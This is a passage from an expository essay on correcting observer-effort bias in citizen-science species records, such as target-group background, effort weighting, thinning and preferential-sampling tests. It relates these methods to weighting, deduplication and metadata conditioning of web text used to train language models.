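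One alternative is to choose the group by observer. Milanesi, Mori and Menchetti (2020), in *Observer‐oriented approach improves species distribution models from citizen science data*, studied 15 Italian mammals on iNaturalist. For each mammal, they took all the other records, including those of plants, made by people who had recorded it. This assumes that someone who has reported a fox would report another if they saw one. They also gave the models the number of records, observers and recording days in each square. AUC rose for all 15 species, including from 0.64 to 0.77 for the red fox. However, they tested the models on held-out data from the same platform, not on independent surveys, so some of the improvement may come from predicting observers' behaviour better.

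### Holding the observer constant

Warton and colleagues proposed a different correction, which doesn't need other species. Taking logarithms turns the product of intensity and effort into a sum:

log λ(x) = log α(x) + log e(x)

They let the first term depend on the environment, such as rainfall and temperature, and the second on *observer variables*, such as the distance to the nearest main road. They fit both terms together to the records. To predict where the species lives, they set the observer variables to the same value everywhere. For *Eucalyptus apiculata*, a tree that grows west of Sydney, they set the distances to main roads and urban areas to zero. The resulting map shows where people would record the tree if every place were next to a road and a town. It puts more of the trees in remote areas than the uncorrected map does.

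The value they choose doesn't matter because it scales the whole map by the same factor, so the map shows only relative values.

This gets around the identifiability problem by assuming that the environment affects only α and that access affects only e. If access changed how a species seemed to respond to rainfall, the two terms would no longer be additive, and Warton and colleagues say that no method could then recover the species' true response. The environmental and access variables also have to vary separately. Near Sydney, main roads tend to follow ridges, so it is hard to tell whether a tree is often recorded on ridges because it grows better there or because botanists can easily drive there. If a plant really does grow more often beside roads, the corrected map would not show it.

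Warton and colleagues compared the methods on 62 species of trees and shrubs, again using separate survey data. Their correction did better than no correction for 52 species and better than the target-group method for 40. But it did much worse for four species, so its average advantage over the target-group method wasn't statistically significant. The region also suited their method, because the number of species varied more than tenfold across it, which makes richness bias severe. They also used the survey data to tune all the models, which isn't possible with presence-only data alone.

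Researchers can also combine the two approaches. *Transnational conservation to anticipate future plant shifts in Europe* used the density of all plant records as an observer variable, along with distances to roads and cities.

### Telling a language model where a text came from

Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) used a similar method, called MeCo, in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*. They put each page's web domain, such as en.wikipedia.org, before its text for the first 90% of training, then left the domains out for the last 10% so that the model would also work without them. A 1.6-billion-parameter model trained this way did as well on ten standard tests as one trained in the ordinary way on 50% more text.

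A user can also put a website's domain in front of a question. On a test of common sense, the model answered 54.7% of questions correctly with no domain, 60.9% with the domain of a trivia site, and 53.6% with the domain of 4chan, a forum known for offensive posts.

The source is a variable during training that the user can fix afterwards, like distance from a road in the eucalyptus model. That model keeps access and environment separate, so any common distance gives the same relative map. A language model has no such separation, so the domain can still affect any part of its answer after the user fixes it, as the 4chan result shows. Choosing Wikipedia's domain means adopting the habits of Wikipedia's writers, who presumably mention spleens as seldom as other people do.

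MeCo may help mainly by marking which pages belong together, rather than by giving information about their source. Replacing each domain with a random code worked just as well in training. *URLs Help, Topics Guide (2025)* also found that the topic or format suggested by an address didn't explain the benefit.

In *MAPLE*, Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026) tested more directly whether sources help a model learn which facts apply where. They trained models on news articles with or without labels giving each article's web address, country and continent. They then asked questions whose answers differ between countries, such as which agency publishes census figures, and told every model which country the question was about. They asked each question about two countries and counted how often a model's preference shifted towards the right answer for both. At 3 billion parameters, the model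 trained with labels did this for 24.1% of 1,700 pairs, compared with 21.4% for the model trained without them.

That is a small gain. Country is also only partly an observer variable, because it affects which answer is true as well as what journalists write about. Mukherjee and colleagues want the model to use the difference between countries, whereas Warton and colleagues hold a variable constant to remove its effect.

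Source labels can also do harm. Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, trained small models on strings of symbols from artificial grammars, some with labels that identified the grammar. They then had the models complete strings without labels. Given the first five symbols, a model trained without labels completed 81% of the strings correctly, while one trained with the fullest labels completed none. Given 25 symbols, the two did about equally well. Training with labels apparently made the model worse at working out the source from a short text.

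### Learning from positive examples alone

Machine-learning researchers have studied presence-only data under another name. In *positive-unlabelled learning*, some of the positive examples have a label and everything else has none, so an unlabelled example may be positive or negative. *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data under the Selected At Random Assumption (2018)* gives the case of doctors who test both ill and healthy patients but store only the positive results. The chance that a positive example with features x gets a label is its propensity score, e(x). Assuming that negative examples never get one,

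chance of a label = chance of being positive × e(x)

This is the ecologists' product with probabilities instead of rates. The simplest methods assume that e is the same for all positive examples. A model that predicts the labels then ranks examples correctly, and its probabilities are off only by an unknown constant factor. For captions, this assumption would mean that people call yellow bananas yellow as often as they call yellow Vespas yellow.

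If labelling is selective but we know the propensity scores, we can weight the labels. When only one yellow banana in 50 gets the label "yellow", each label counts as 50 yellow bananas. *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption (2018)* deals with the harder case in which nobody knows the scores. Its method alternates between estimating which unlabelled examples are positive and estimating the propensity scores, much like Dawid and Skene's. In experiments, the method predicted better than methods that assume all positive examples are equally likely to be labelled.

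The method still needs assumptions about how people chose what to label. One such assumption is that the choice depends on only some of the features, which is similar to assuming that roads affect where botanists look but not where trees grow. The caption network built by Misra and colleagues, which estimates presence and mention separately, also relies on such assumptions. Weighting also can't recover a kind of example that nobody labels, because the data contains no labeled examples of it to weight.

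### What would a target group be for text?

A target group for text would be a set of things that the same writers mention for the same reasons. Suppose we want to use web pages to compare how common bakeries are in different cities. People write far more about Paris than about most cities, so the number of pages that mention a bakery is a poor measure. Other small shops on the same review sites would make a reasonable target group, because a city with many reviewers also gets more reviews of its hardware shops. This comparison would estimate bakeries' share of small shops rather than their number. The estimate would be too high for Paris if tourists there are especially likely to review bakeries, just as hikers looking for orchids inflated the orchids' share in the hills.

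For left-handedness, the group might be other incidental facts about a person, such as height or eye colour, on pages by the same writers. This would correct for people writing at greater length about the famous. It wouldn't make novelists comparable with tennis players, because left-handedness matters in tennis and eye colour doesn't. Adding the type of page as an observer variable would hardly help, since sports pages are mostly about athletes and literary pages mostly about writers. This is a more extreme form of the problem of roads that follow ridges.

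The method fails when people leave something out because everybody knows it. Writers mention a banana's colour mainly when it is unusual, so books mention green bananas more often than yellow ones. Bananas of other colours are the obvious target group for yellow bananas, because they appear in the same books and in the same kinds of sentence, but the group doesn't share the same effort. Correcting with this group would lead us to conclude that more bananas are green than yellow. A group of equally obvious facts, such as that lemons are yellow, might share the effort better, but to choose one we would already have to know which facts people find too obvious to mention.

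## What does weighting by observer effort correct?

Target-group background cancels observer effort without measuring it. When ecologists can measure or estimate effort, they can correct for it directly by counting heavily observed places less and thinly observed places more. This is called *effort weighting*. Some common ways of preparing web text for language models do much the same thing.

### Counting by the chance of collection

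The standard method is inverse-probability weighting. If an example had a probability π of entering the data, it counts 1/π times. A pond that volunteers had a one in 20 chance of visiting therefore stands for 20 ponds. To estimate the average of some quantity y, we sum over the ponds that somebody visited:

Σ(yᵢ / πᵢ) / Σ(1 / πᵢ)

Suppose volunteers visit half the lowland ponds in a county but only 5% of the upland ones, and never miss a toad:

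| | Lowland | Upland | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ponds | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Ponds with toads | 600 | 200 | 800 (40%) |
| Visited ponds | 500 | 50 | 550 |
| Visited ponds with toads | 300 | 10 | 310 (56%) |
| Weight of each visited pond | 2 | 20 | |
| Weighted number with toads | 600 | 200 | 800 (40%) |

The weights recover the true share but make the estimate less precise, because half of it now depends on 50 upland ponds. By the common approximation (Σw)² / Σw², where w is each pond's weight, the 550 visits give about as much precision as 182 equally weighted ones.

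Now suppose volunteers overlook the toads at half the ponds that have them. They record toads at 150 lowland ponds and 5 upland ones, and the weighted estimate drops to 20%. The weights still balance the lowlands against the uplands correctly, but each pond where somebody overlooked the toads now counts as 2 or 20 ponds without toads. So weighting corrects uneven coverage but doesn't restore what observers leave out. Similarly, a developer could weight photographs so that each country counts in proportion to its population, but the captions still wouldn't mention that the bananas are yellow.

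The method also requires that π is known and never zero. If nobody visits ponds above 800 metres, there are no records from them to weight. If π is tiny but not zero, a single pond may determine the result. Bowler, Boyd and colleagues (2025), in *Treating gaps and biases in biodiversity data as a missing data problem*, suggest merging such places into broader categories or capping the weights. Both remedies make the estimate steadier but bring back some of the bias.

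### When do gaps matter?

In a survey with a random design, the organisers know π because they chose it. Volunteers choose for themselves, so ecologists have to predict π from conditions such as land cover and distance to a road. Whether that works depends on why the data are missing, and Bowler and colleagues borrow three categories from statistics:

- *Missing completely at random.* The gaps have nothing to do with the species, as when volunteers have time only at weekends. The estimate is less precise but not biased.
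- *Missing at random.* The gaps depend on conditions that also affect the species, but the analysis includes all of those conditions. Roads are an example if the analyst has a road map. Weights can correct this bias.
- *Missing not at random.* The gaps depend on something unmeasured or on the species itself, as when people visit a marsh because somebody reported a rare bird there. Ordinary weights can't correct this.

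Whether weighting can correct a gap depends partly on which variables the analyst includes. If the analyst leaves out road density, weighting can't correct a gap that it could have corrected with that variable included.

Bowler and colleagues simulated a landscape of 400 cells in which habitat quality affected both the number of animals and the chance that anybody counted them. They compared weighting with discarding surplus data and with predicting the missing counts. All three reduced the bias. Weighting did best, and discarding data did worst and gave the least precise estimates. But every method did worse when the analyst had only a rough measure of habitat quality, as real analysts usually do. In one study of a fairly well-understood ecosystem, the chosen variables had only limited success in reducing bias.

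### Thinning and checklists

Many ecologists nevertheless prefer to discard some of their records, or "thin" them, because thinning is simple. It gives the kept records a weight of 1 and the discarded ones a weight of 0. Mestre-Tomás (2025), in *GeoThinneR*, describes three methods. One removes records until no two are closer than a chosen distance, another keeps a fixed number per grid square, and the third rounds the coordinates and removes duplicates.

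In one example, Mestre-Tomás scattered 100 random points over an area of one degree by one degree, then thinned them so that the remaining points were at least 10 km apart. Only 46 were left, even though the points had no uneven observer effort to correct. Thinning removes records that are close together, whether they are clustered because observers gathered there or because animals did.

Weighting by observer effort may also make little difference. Johnston, Matechou and Dennis (2022) report in *Outstanding challenges and future directions for biodiversity monitoring using citizen science data* that thinning has often had a negligible effect on ecological conclusions, and that weights may matter much only where data are very sparse.

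Checklists are more informative because they measure effort directly. eBird's users state how long they watched and how far they travelled, so an analyst can compare lists made with similar effort. But the number of species recorded in an hour also depends on the observer. Johnston and colleagues analysed complete lists made by 2,000 eBird users in New York State each May from 2002 to 2020. The average number of species recorded per hour fell over the period because people who joined later generally recorded fewer, even though individual observers recorded more as the years passed. An analyst who corrected only for hours could mistake the arrival of beginners for a decline in birds.

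Johnston and colleagues also compared complete lists with lists on which people had reported only some of the birds they saw. The rarer a species was, the more its share of the incomplete lists tended to exceed its share of the complete ones. Knowing how many hours people spent looking wouldn't correct this, because the difference comes from which sightings they chose to report.

### OCELOT and its two billion records

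In *OCELOT*, van Merriënboer, Harrell and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind and Google Research applied effort weighting on a much larger scale. They trained a neural network to predict, from a place's coordinates and a numerical summary of satellite images, which of 100,000 species people would record there.

The researchers started with 2.91 billion records from the Global Biodiversity Information Facility. They first kept at most one record per species per day in each cell about 600 metres across, which removed 838.7 million records, or 28.8%. This rule is meant to limit duplicates from people who photograph the same plant several times and from crowds who all report the same rare bird. To choose the limits, the researchers calculated how often two nearby records belong to different species. This figure fell as they shrank the area and the period, until it levelled off at about 600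 metres and one day.

They then grouped the remaining 2.07 billion records into 198 million cells of about 10 metres. The median cell had one record and the average cell about ten, but the busiest had 557,649.

Such lopsided counts make training with ordinary weights unstable. Multiplying each cell's training error by its number of records would make every record count equally, but the network learns from random batches of 4,096 cells, and a batch that included the busiest cell would change the network far more than any other. The counts roughly follow a Pareto distribution, in which the chance of exceeding x falls in proportion to x^(−α). Here α is about 0.9, and the variance is infinite for any α up to 2. So van Merriënboer and colleagues left the errors unweighted and drew busy cells more often. On average, this changes the network in the same way as weighting would, but in steadier steps.

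Drawing cells also gave them a way to correct for effort. They made the chance of drawing a cell proportional to

N^T

Every record counts equally at T = 1, so popular places dominate, while every cell counts equally at T = 0. At T = 0.5, training samples a cell with 10,000 records 100 times as often as a cell with one. Each record in a cell of N records has a weight of N^(T−1). When T is 0, this weight is 1/N, which is inverse-probability weighting with the number of records standing in for π.

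| T | Skill in hidden regions | Species identification (%) | eBird range maps (%) | IUCN range maps (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.107 | 86.6 | 80.8 | 72.9 |
| 0.5 | 0.115 | 86.4 | 83.2 | 74.2 |
| 1 | 0.107 | 85.5 | 84.2 | 72.8 |

The researchers hid blocks of land between about 9 and 600 km wide during training. The skill score measures how well OCELOT then ranked locations in those blocks for each species, with 0 being no better than chance and 1 being perfect. The score was highest at T = 0.5. Van Merriënboer and colleagues think that T = 1 gives too much influence to urban hotspots, while T = 0 gives too much to cells with a single, possibly unrepresentative record.

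The gain from 0.107 to 0.115 is modest, though it is several times the variation between training runs. By comparison, adding the satellite data to a model that had only coordinates raised the score from 0.076 to 0.115. The test records from the hidden regions came from people who had visited them, so the score is an indirect guide to places that nobody has visited.

The number of records is also an imperfect measure of effort, because one visit to a species-rich place produces many records. At 122,548 eBird hotspots, the number of checklists rose roughly as N^0.85. Dividing by checklists instead of records would correspond to a T of about 0.15. The best value was nearer 0.5, which suggests it is a compromise between correcting for effort and avoiding noisy cells rather than an estimate of effort.

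Like target-group background, OCELOT assumes that all species at a place receive the same effort. This fails when, for example, birdwatchers spend extra time in good warbler habitat. In the derivation by van Merriënboer and colleagues, the difference in effort then remains in the final estimate for any value of T.

### Which population should the data represent?

No single T was best on every test. For identifying species with the help of location, 0 was slightly better than the other values. The best value was 1 for matching eBird's range maps of North American birds and 0.5 for matching the International Union for Conservation of Nature's range maps. eBird made its maps from its own records, which are also part of OCELOT's training data, so a model that gives more weight to the places birdwatchers visit has an advantage on the eBird test.

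The results differ because a weight always refers to a target. In general, the weight of an example is

share of such examples in the target / share of such examples in the data

Weighting by 1/π is the case where every member of the target counts once. Bowler and colleagues conclude that a dataset is biased only in relation to a question. For example, the British bat survey weights its data to allow for different rates of surveying in England, Scotland and Wales, except for the serotine bat. Serotines live only in southern England, so giving Scottish sites extra weight would add no information about them.

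A model can learn a relationship correctly from uneven coverage as long as the relationship is the same where data are scarce as where they are plentiful. For example, if a plant becomes steadily more common with altitude, a survey of the lower slopes can reveal the correct trend, although its estimate of the average number of plants will be too low. If the plant becomes rare again near the summit, the same survey will miss the decline.

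A language model's target could be the web as it is, the questions that users ask, or the world that the text describes, and each target calls for different weights on the training data. Web frequencies need no correction if the aim is to predict web text, but they need a large correction if the aim is to serve speakers of Swahili as well as speakers of English.

### What is effort on the web?

If the target is all web pages, the π of a page is roughly

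chance that a crawler fetches it × chance that software recognises its language × chance that a filter accepts it

If the goal is to estimate what people know or do, the weights also need to account for the chance that somebody wrote it down, which crawler logs don't record.

Web crawlers revisit pages much as observers revisit places. *FineWeb2* (2025), a text collection covering more than 1,000 languages, combines 96 snapshots of the web that the Common Crawl project made between 2013 and 2024. A page that stayed online unchanged could appear in dozens of them. Some sites and authors also produce more text than others. A forum user who posts every day is like a birdwatcher who reports from the same park every morning, and a text version of OCELOT's thinning might keep one post per author, subject and day.

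Language-recognition software excludes some writers more than others. An older collection, mC4, kept pages only if the software was at least 70% confident of the language. *FineWeb2* reports the best results for Swahili with a threshold of about 30%, and even that removed almost 65% of the data. The software also accepts pages in the wrong language. For some rarer languages with a close and more common relative, over 90% of the pages collected were in the common language. Weighting such a collection more heavily would mostly add more of those pages.

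Quality filters add another bias. *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) examines a widely used filter that its makers trained to select text resembling instructions and answers to questions. The filter kept too little programming-related text, and models trained on its selection did worse on code than models trained on a more varied selection.

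Developers could measure this kind of exclusion, because they have the pages that the filter rejected. If the filter accepts 50% of encyclopedia pages and 10% of forum pages, each accepted forum page could count five times as much as an accepted encyclopedia page. But the accepted forum pages most resemble the kind of text the filter selects for, so the weights would restore the forums' share of the data but not the way most people write on forums. In Bowler and colleagues' terms, the rejected pages are "missing not at random".

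### Deduplication and mixing as effort corrections

Removing duplicates is the closest thing to thinning in the preparation of web text. Van Merriënboer and colleagues describe their sampling rule as a soft form of deduplication. *FineWeb2* grouped near-identical documents into clusters and recorded how many copies each contained. It kept one document per cluster, which is like setting T to 0.

They then partly reversed this. Documents with no copies or very many copies tended to fail their quality filters, while those with a moderate number did better. So they repeated documents from the best cluster sizes up to ten times, and the resulting models were generally better. The number of copies apparently reflects a document's usefulness as well as how often people and crawlers copied it.

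Multilingual models use a rule of the same form as OCELOT's. Li, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Upsample or Upweight?*, describe temperature sampling, in which the chance of drawing text from a language is proportional to

(amount of text in the language)^(1/τ)

The temperature τ corresponds to 1/T. mC4 has 2,733 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of English and 1 billion of Swahili. At τ = 3.33, the value used for the model mT5, English gets only about 11 times as much training as Swahili, so each piece of Swahili text appears in training about 250 times as often as each piece of English text.

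Li and colleagues proved that drawing a language more often and multiplying its errors have the same effect if the model learns from all the data at once. With random batches, drawing the language more often gives steadier updates, as van Merriënboer and colleagues also found. In translation experiments, drawing smaller languages more often made learning faster but also made the model more likely to memorise their data. Li and colleagues therefore started with a high temperature, which draws smaller languages more often, and lowered it partway through training. Compared with no correction, this schedule raised translation scores by 3.1 points for the smallest languages and lowered them by 0.2 for the largest.

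DoReMi, which first trains small models to find out which kinds of text need more weight, gave similar results. It is a form of domain reweighting, which changes the mix of sources such as books, code and Wikipedia. Its effect on the data resembles that of effort weighting, but it sets weights by how badly a model performs on each source, while effort weighting sets them by how likely the text was to be collected.

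Such corrections can only use the text that exists. In *FineWeb2*, 70% of language-script pairs got more than half their documents from sites related to the Bible or Wikipedia. Giving one of these languages more weight would add scripture and encyclopedia articles but hardly any everyday conversation. The categories being weighted may also be too broad. *Fine PT-PT Web* (2026) is a collection of text from Portugal, created because multilingual collections blur regional variants. Giving Portuguese as a whole more weight wouldn't change the balance between text from Portugal and text from Brazil.

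Another approach is to ignore categories and try to cover the whole range of web text evenly. Ma and colleagues tested this by representing each document as a point in space and sampling less from crowded regions. Models trained on half the documents, chosen this way, averaged 47.5% on seven tests of language understanding, compared with 47.7% for a random half. With 40% of the documents, the even sample scored 48.0% and the random one 47.7%. Ma and colleagues' own method, which favours documents unlike those already chosen, did slightly better, scoring 48.2% with half the documents and 48.9% with 40%. These tests don't measure concept distortion, so they are weak evidence about it.

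Weighting web text by observer effort also raises a problem of principle, because subjects have no equal units like square kilometres. Ecologists can ask what their records would look like if people visited every square kilometre of forest equally, since the forest exists whether or not anybody visits it. A subject may be rare on the web because few people with internet access know about it or because there is little to say about it, and the density of documents doesn't distinguish between these causes.

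### Do large networks ignore the weights?

Even correct weights may have little effect on what a large network learns. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks to distinguish cats from dogs using 5,000 pictures of each, weighting one animal up to 256 times as heavily as the other. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test pictures a network classified as dogs. After 1,000 passes through the data, they had no clear relationship to that number. The effect of weighting also faded when Byrd and Lipton trained BERT to recognise paraphrases, but only after more than 100 passes, and people usually stop after three or four.

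A simple model has to make some mistakes, and weights influence which ones. A network that classifies every training example correctly makes no training mistakes for the weights to influence, but it can still lower its training loss by becoming more confident. As it does, the examples nearest the boundary between cats and dogs come to determine where that boundary lies. Doubling a picture's weight is like adding an identical copy, which leaves the nearest examples where they were. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) explain this mathematically in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*.

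Discarding examples is different because it can remove the ones nearest the boundary. Byrd and Lipton found that thinning one class changed a network's predictions, and that weighting didn't undo the change. A penalty on large network parameters restored some of the weighting's influence. They considered this remedy awkward because the strength of the correction would then depend on a setting unrelated to how people collected the data.

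Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, replied that the cause is the usual loss function, not the size of the network. That loss shrinks exponentially as the network becomes more confident. With a loss that shrinks more slowly, as a power of confidence, the weights kept their influence, and test accuracy was up to 9% higher than with the usual loss and weights. Their proof, which covers only linear classifiers, also implies that 1/π isn't always the best weight for a slower-shrinking loss. In the case they analysed, the rarer class needed a weight of about 1,000 when the other class was ten times as common.

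More recently, Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026) replied in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early* that weights affect the timing of learning. They trained a small network on four handwritten digits, two with 100 examples each and two with 10 each. Without weights, the network learned to tell the common digits apart by step 40 and the rare ones by step 183. With weights, it learned both at a similar pace and did well on all four by step 70. In their mathematical model, weights change the order in which the network learns the classes but not the end result of training. Weighting each example by 1/√N, where N is the size of its class, makes the network learn the classes at about the same rate. OCELOT's T = 0.5 gives each record this same weight, though van Merriënboer and colleagues chose that value by trial.

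The objection probably applies less to the main training of language models. They usually train on most of their text only a few times, and the same opening words can continue in many ways, so they can't predict every next word correctly. OCELOT can't make every prediction correctly either, because many species share the same surroundings. Its training drew about 100 times as many cells as the data contains, and the choice of T still affected the results.

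A model memorises small collections more easily, because giving more weight to a language with little text means repeating that text. In one of Li and colleagues' experiments, the model began to memorise its 600,000 Romanian sentence pairs while it was still improving on 40 million French ones.

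## How can a distortion be detected?

Weights, target groups and source labels help only if somebody knows that the data are distorted and has some idea why. Collecting more data doesn't remove the error caused by habits that most people share, and a short formula gives the size of that error.

### Why size doesn't help

Suppose a dataset contains a share f of a population. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, showed that the average in the dataset differs from the average in the population by

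error = ρ × √((1 − f) / f) × σ

Here σ is the standard deviation of the quantity (a measure of how much members of the population differ), and ρ (rho) is the correlation between a member's value and whether anybody recorded that member. The formula is pure algebra, so it holds however people collected the data, as long as the recorded values are correct.

In a random sample from a population of N members, ρ is typically only about 1/√N, which is tiny if the population is large. A shared habit can keep ρ well above that. By comparing the resulting error with the error of a random sample, Meng worked out how many random records a dataset is worth:

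effective sample size ≈ f / (1 − f) × 1 / ρ²

If a dataset has 10 million records from a population of a billion, and ρ is 0.01, then f is 0.01 and the dataset is equivalent to 0.0101 × 10,000, or about 100, random records.

Even a correlation of 0.01 between having a trait and being recorded can produce an error much larger than the usual margin of error. If half the population has the trait, the correlation is 0.01 when people record 1.1% of the members with the trait and 0.9% of those without. The trait's share of the records is then 55% instead of 50%, while the margin of error for 10 million records is ±0.03 points. If people recorded ten times as many members with the same preference (11% and 9%), the share would still be 55%, and the margin of error would shrink to ±0.01 points.

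Meng estimated a ρ of about −0.005 for plans to vote for Donald Trump in a large 2016 survey of Americans. With that correlation, an estimate from 2.3 million responses is about as accurate as one from 400 random responses. He could calculate ρ only because the election result was known. A sample contains data only on the people it recorded, so it has no direct information about how they differ from everyone else.

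*Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley et al., 2021) made a similar check by comparing two large surveys with vaccination records. One survey, run through Facebook, had about 250,000 responses a week, and the other, run by the Census Bureau, had about 75,000. By May 2021, they overestimated the share of adults with a first dose by 17 and 14 percentage points, respectively, while an Axios-Ipsos poll of about 1,000 people was off by 4.2 points. The Facebook survey's estimate was about as accurate as one from a random sample of fewer than 10 people.

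The Facebook survey's counterpart in India did worse. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* reports that the survey's estimates from about 25,000 people were off by an average of 37%, compared with 14% for a designed survey of about 2,700 people.

*Big data, big problems* (2021), a reply to Bradley and colleagues, objects that ρ leaves out errors unrelated to who is in the sample and doesn't show whether a survey can track trends. A survey that is 15 points too high every week still shows the right increase from one week to the next. This works only if the error stays constant, and in India it ranged from 25% to 45% within about four months. Both sides agree that a rising ρ needn't mean that people's habits have become worse. In the invented example, going from 10 million to 100 million records raises ρ from 0.01 to 0.033, although the preference and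 the error stay the same.

### Signs of preference within the data

Analysts can sometimes find traces of a habit in the data alone if they are willing to assume something about how the quantity varies. Diggle, Menezes and Su (2009), in *Geostatistical Inference Under Preferential Sampling*, studied measurements from places that somebody had chosen. Sampling is *preferential* if the choice of places depends statistically on the values there, as when a mining company drills mostly where it expects rich ore. In their model, the density of sampled places is

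exp(α + β × S(x))

where S(x) is how far the value at place x lies above or below the mean. If β is zero, there is no preference. If it is positive, people favour places with high values.

In one simulation, a quantity had a mean of 4 and was sampled with a strong preference for places where it was high (β = 2). A standard method that did not account for this preference overestimated the value at a point near the centre of the map by about 1. When the sampled places were just as clustered but unrelated to the values, the average error was close to zero. Clustered data are therefore not necessarily biased, which is one more reason to be careful about thinning.

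*A fast Monte Carlo test for preferential sampling* (Watson, 2020) presents a test that needs no second dataset. The analyst uses the measurements to estimate the quantity everywhere, then checks whether the estimates are higher or lower where the sampled places are closer together. The analyst repeats this with many simulated sets of places, chosen without regard to the values. If the relationship is stronger in the real data than in nearly all the simulations, the sampling was probably preferential.

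Watson applied the test to the stations that measured black smoke in Britain in 1966. When Watson measured crowding using two or more neighbours, the relationship was stronger than in about 99% of the simulations. It remained just as strong after Watson allowed for population density, so the stations' locations depended on more than where people lived.

The test relies on the assumption that the quantity changes smoothly from place to place. It loses power when values vary over short distances or when something else strongly affects where people sample. It also relies on the preference running in one direction, so it could fail if people sought out both the cleanest and the dirtiest places.

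A subject with many documents on the web corresponds to a crowded place. A researcher could test whether restaurants get higher ratings in the parts of a city where people review the most restaurants. The test wouldn't detect that people leave out a fact such as the colour of bananas, because it can only compare recorded values.

Even when there is a preference, its direction can be hard to establish. Diggle and colleagues analysed lead in moss from Galicia, in northern Spain. Collectors had sampled 63 places unevenly in 1997 and 132 places on a roughly regular grid in 2000. The average was higher in 1997, either because the collectors had favoured polluted places or because pollution had since fallen. Diggle and colleagues allowed the true mean to change and estimated that the 1997 collectors had favoured *less* polluted places (β = −2.2). If they had assumed that pollution stayed the same,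 they would have concluded that the collectors had favoured more polluted places.

The 1997 data contain some evidence for their answer, since lead levels were lower in the heavily sampled north than in the south. Watson's test on those data also supported it, though not always strongly, with p-values from 0.01 to 0.09 depending on the number of neighbours. But when Diggle and colleagues fitted their model to the 1997 data alone, they could estimate β only very imprecisely. They needed the regular grid from 2000 as a reference sample.

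How much harm a preference does depends on what one wants to learn. Lu, Xu and colleagues (2025) proved in *On Ignorability of Preferential Sampling in Geostatistics* that in an extended version of this model, ordinary regression gets only the overall level wrong and estimates the relationships correctly. If officials put smoke monitors in smoky places, average smoke will seem too high, but the estimated effect of altitude on smoke can still be right. This requires the preference to be equally strong everywhere. If officials sought out smoke in the lowlands but not in the hills, the estimated effect of altitude would also be wrong.

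### Comparing sources and hiding regions

A simpler check is to compare sources whose contributors have different habits. If the sources conflict about the same thing, as with the captions people wrote under different instructions, at least one is distorted.

Agreement between surveys is much weaker evidence. The two large American vaccine surveys were only 3 points apart, so comparing them would have suggested a small error, when the error was at least 14 points. *Evaluating the accuracy of survey data* compared 34 German vaccination surveys with official figures. Of the 29 that differed significantly, 24 were too high, so adding more surveys would not have revealed the direction of the error.

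Another check is to exclude whole regions from training and test the model on them. Test examples chosen at random come from the same places as the training examples, so a model can score well by learning what is peculiar to those places. Sierra, Gillespie and colleagues (2025) measured the difference in *DivShift*, using photographs of plants from iNaturalist. A classifier identified 70.6% of the photographs in a random test set, but 66.3% when the test photographs came from 50-kilometre squares excluded from training. Some of that gap may reflect different plants growing in different places. This check also can't detect a habit that volunteers have everywhere, such as ignoring grasses.

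### Splitting the data by a known habit

The main purpose of *DivShift* was to measure the effects of specific biases. Sierra and colleagues took about 7.3 million photographs of 7,607 plant species from western North America and split them by known sources of bias. One split separated land that people have heavily modified from wilderness. Another separated "casual" users, with fewer than 50 verified observations, from "engaged" users, with more than 1,000. A third separated the City Nature Challenge, an annual event at which people try to record as many species as possible, from the rest of the year.

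For each part, they trained a small image classifier on 80% of the photographs, then tested it on the remaining 20% and on the other part. They also measured how much the mix of species differed between the two parts, using the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. To allow for chance, they subtracted the distance between the training and test photographs within the same part. The table gives this label shift multiplied by 100, and the change in accuracy when the classifier was tested on the other part instead of its own.

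| Trained on | Tested on | Label shift | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wilderness | Modified land | 49.3 | −35.3 |
| Modified land | Wilderness | 71.9 | −11.3 |
| City Nature Challenge | Rest of the year | 19.5 | −17.9 |
| Rest of the year | City Nature Challenge | 36.4 | +1.9 |
| Casual users | Engaged users | 26.7 | −23.1 |
| Engaged users | Casual users | 33.2 | +4.9 |
| British Columbia | Washington | 28.4 | −8.9 |
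| California | British Columbia | 79.0 | −29.1 |

Sierra and colleagues call the biases weak because the loss of accuracy was smaller than the label shift in all 19 of their comparisons. The two numbers have different units, so comparing them doesn't show that the biases are weak. There is no reason a label shift of 20 should correspond to a loss of 20 points.

Comparing the rows is more useful. Scores fell by 23.1 points from casual to engaged users but by only 8.9 from British Columbia to Washington, although the label shifts were almost the same, so something other than the mix of species must have mattered. Sierra and colleagues suspect that casual users take worse photographs. But both classifiers did better on casual users' photographs than on engaged users', which suggests that engaged users photograph plants that are harder to identify.

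The training data also included far more photographs from modified land (6.6 million) than from wilderness (141,000), even though wilderness covers about 48% of the region and heavily modified land about 37%. A classifier trained on so few photographs would probably do badly whatever the volunteers' habits. Sierra and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't establish which bias caused a loss.

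A better classifier didn't close the gap. A more modern network trained on casual users' photographs identified 79.0% of casual users' test photographs, but its accuracy was also lower on engaged users' photographs, by 23.1 points. When accuracy was averaged over species, so that rare plants counted as much as common ones, the drop was 21.0 points for the modern network and 12.5 for the small one.

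Sierra and colleagues tested each classifier only on species in its training data, so a plant that casual users never photograph doesn't lower the score of the classifier trained on their photos. The method can reveal some effects of uneven coverage, but somebody has to suspect the habit first, and a species that nobody records won't appear in either part of the data.

### Checking against a reference sample

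The most direct evidence comes from a reference sample, a small set of data collected by a known design. *Identifying and correcting spatial bias in opportunistic citizen science data*, a Norwegian study of moose, roe deer and reindeer, used data from tracking collars as its reference sample. The researchers had 659 sightings by volunteers and the locations of about 500 collared animals. They kept only summer records, and limited the collar locations to hours when people are usually outdoors.

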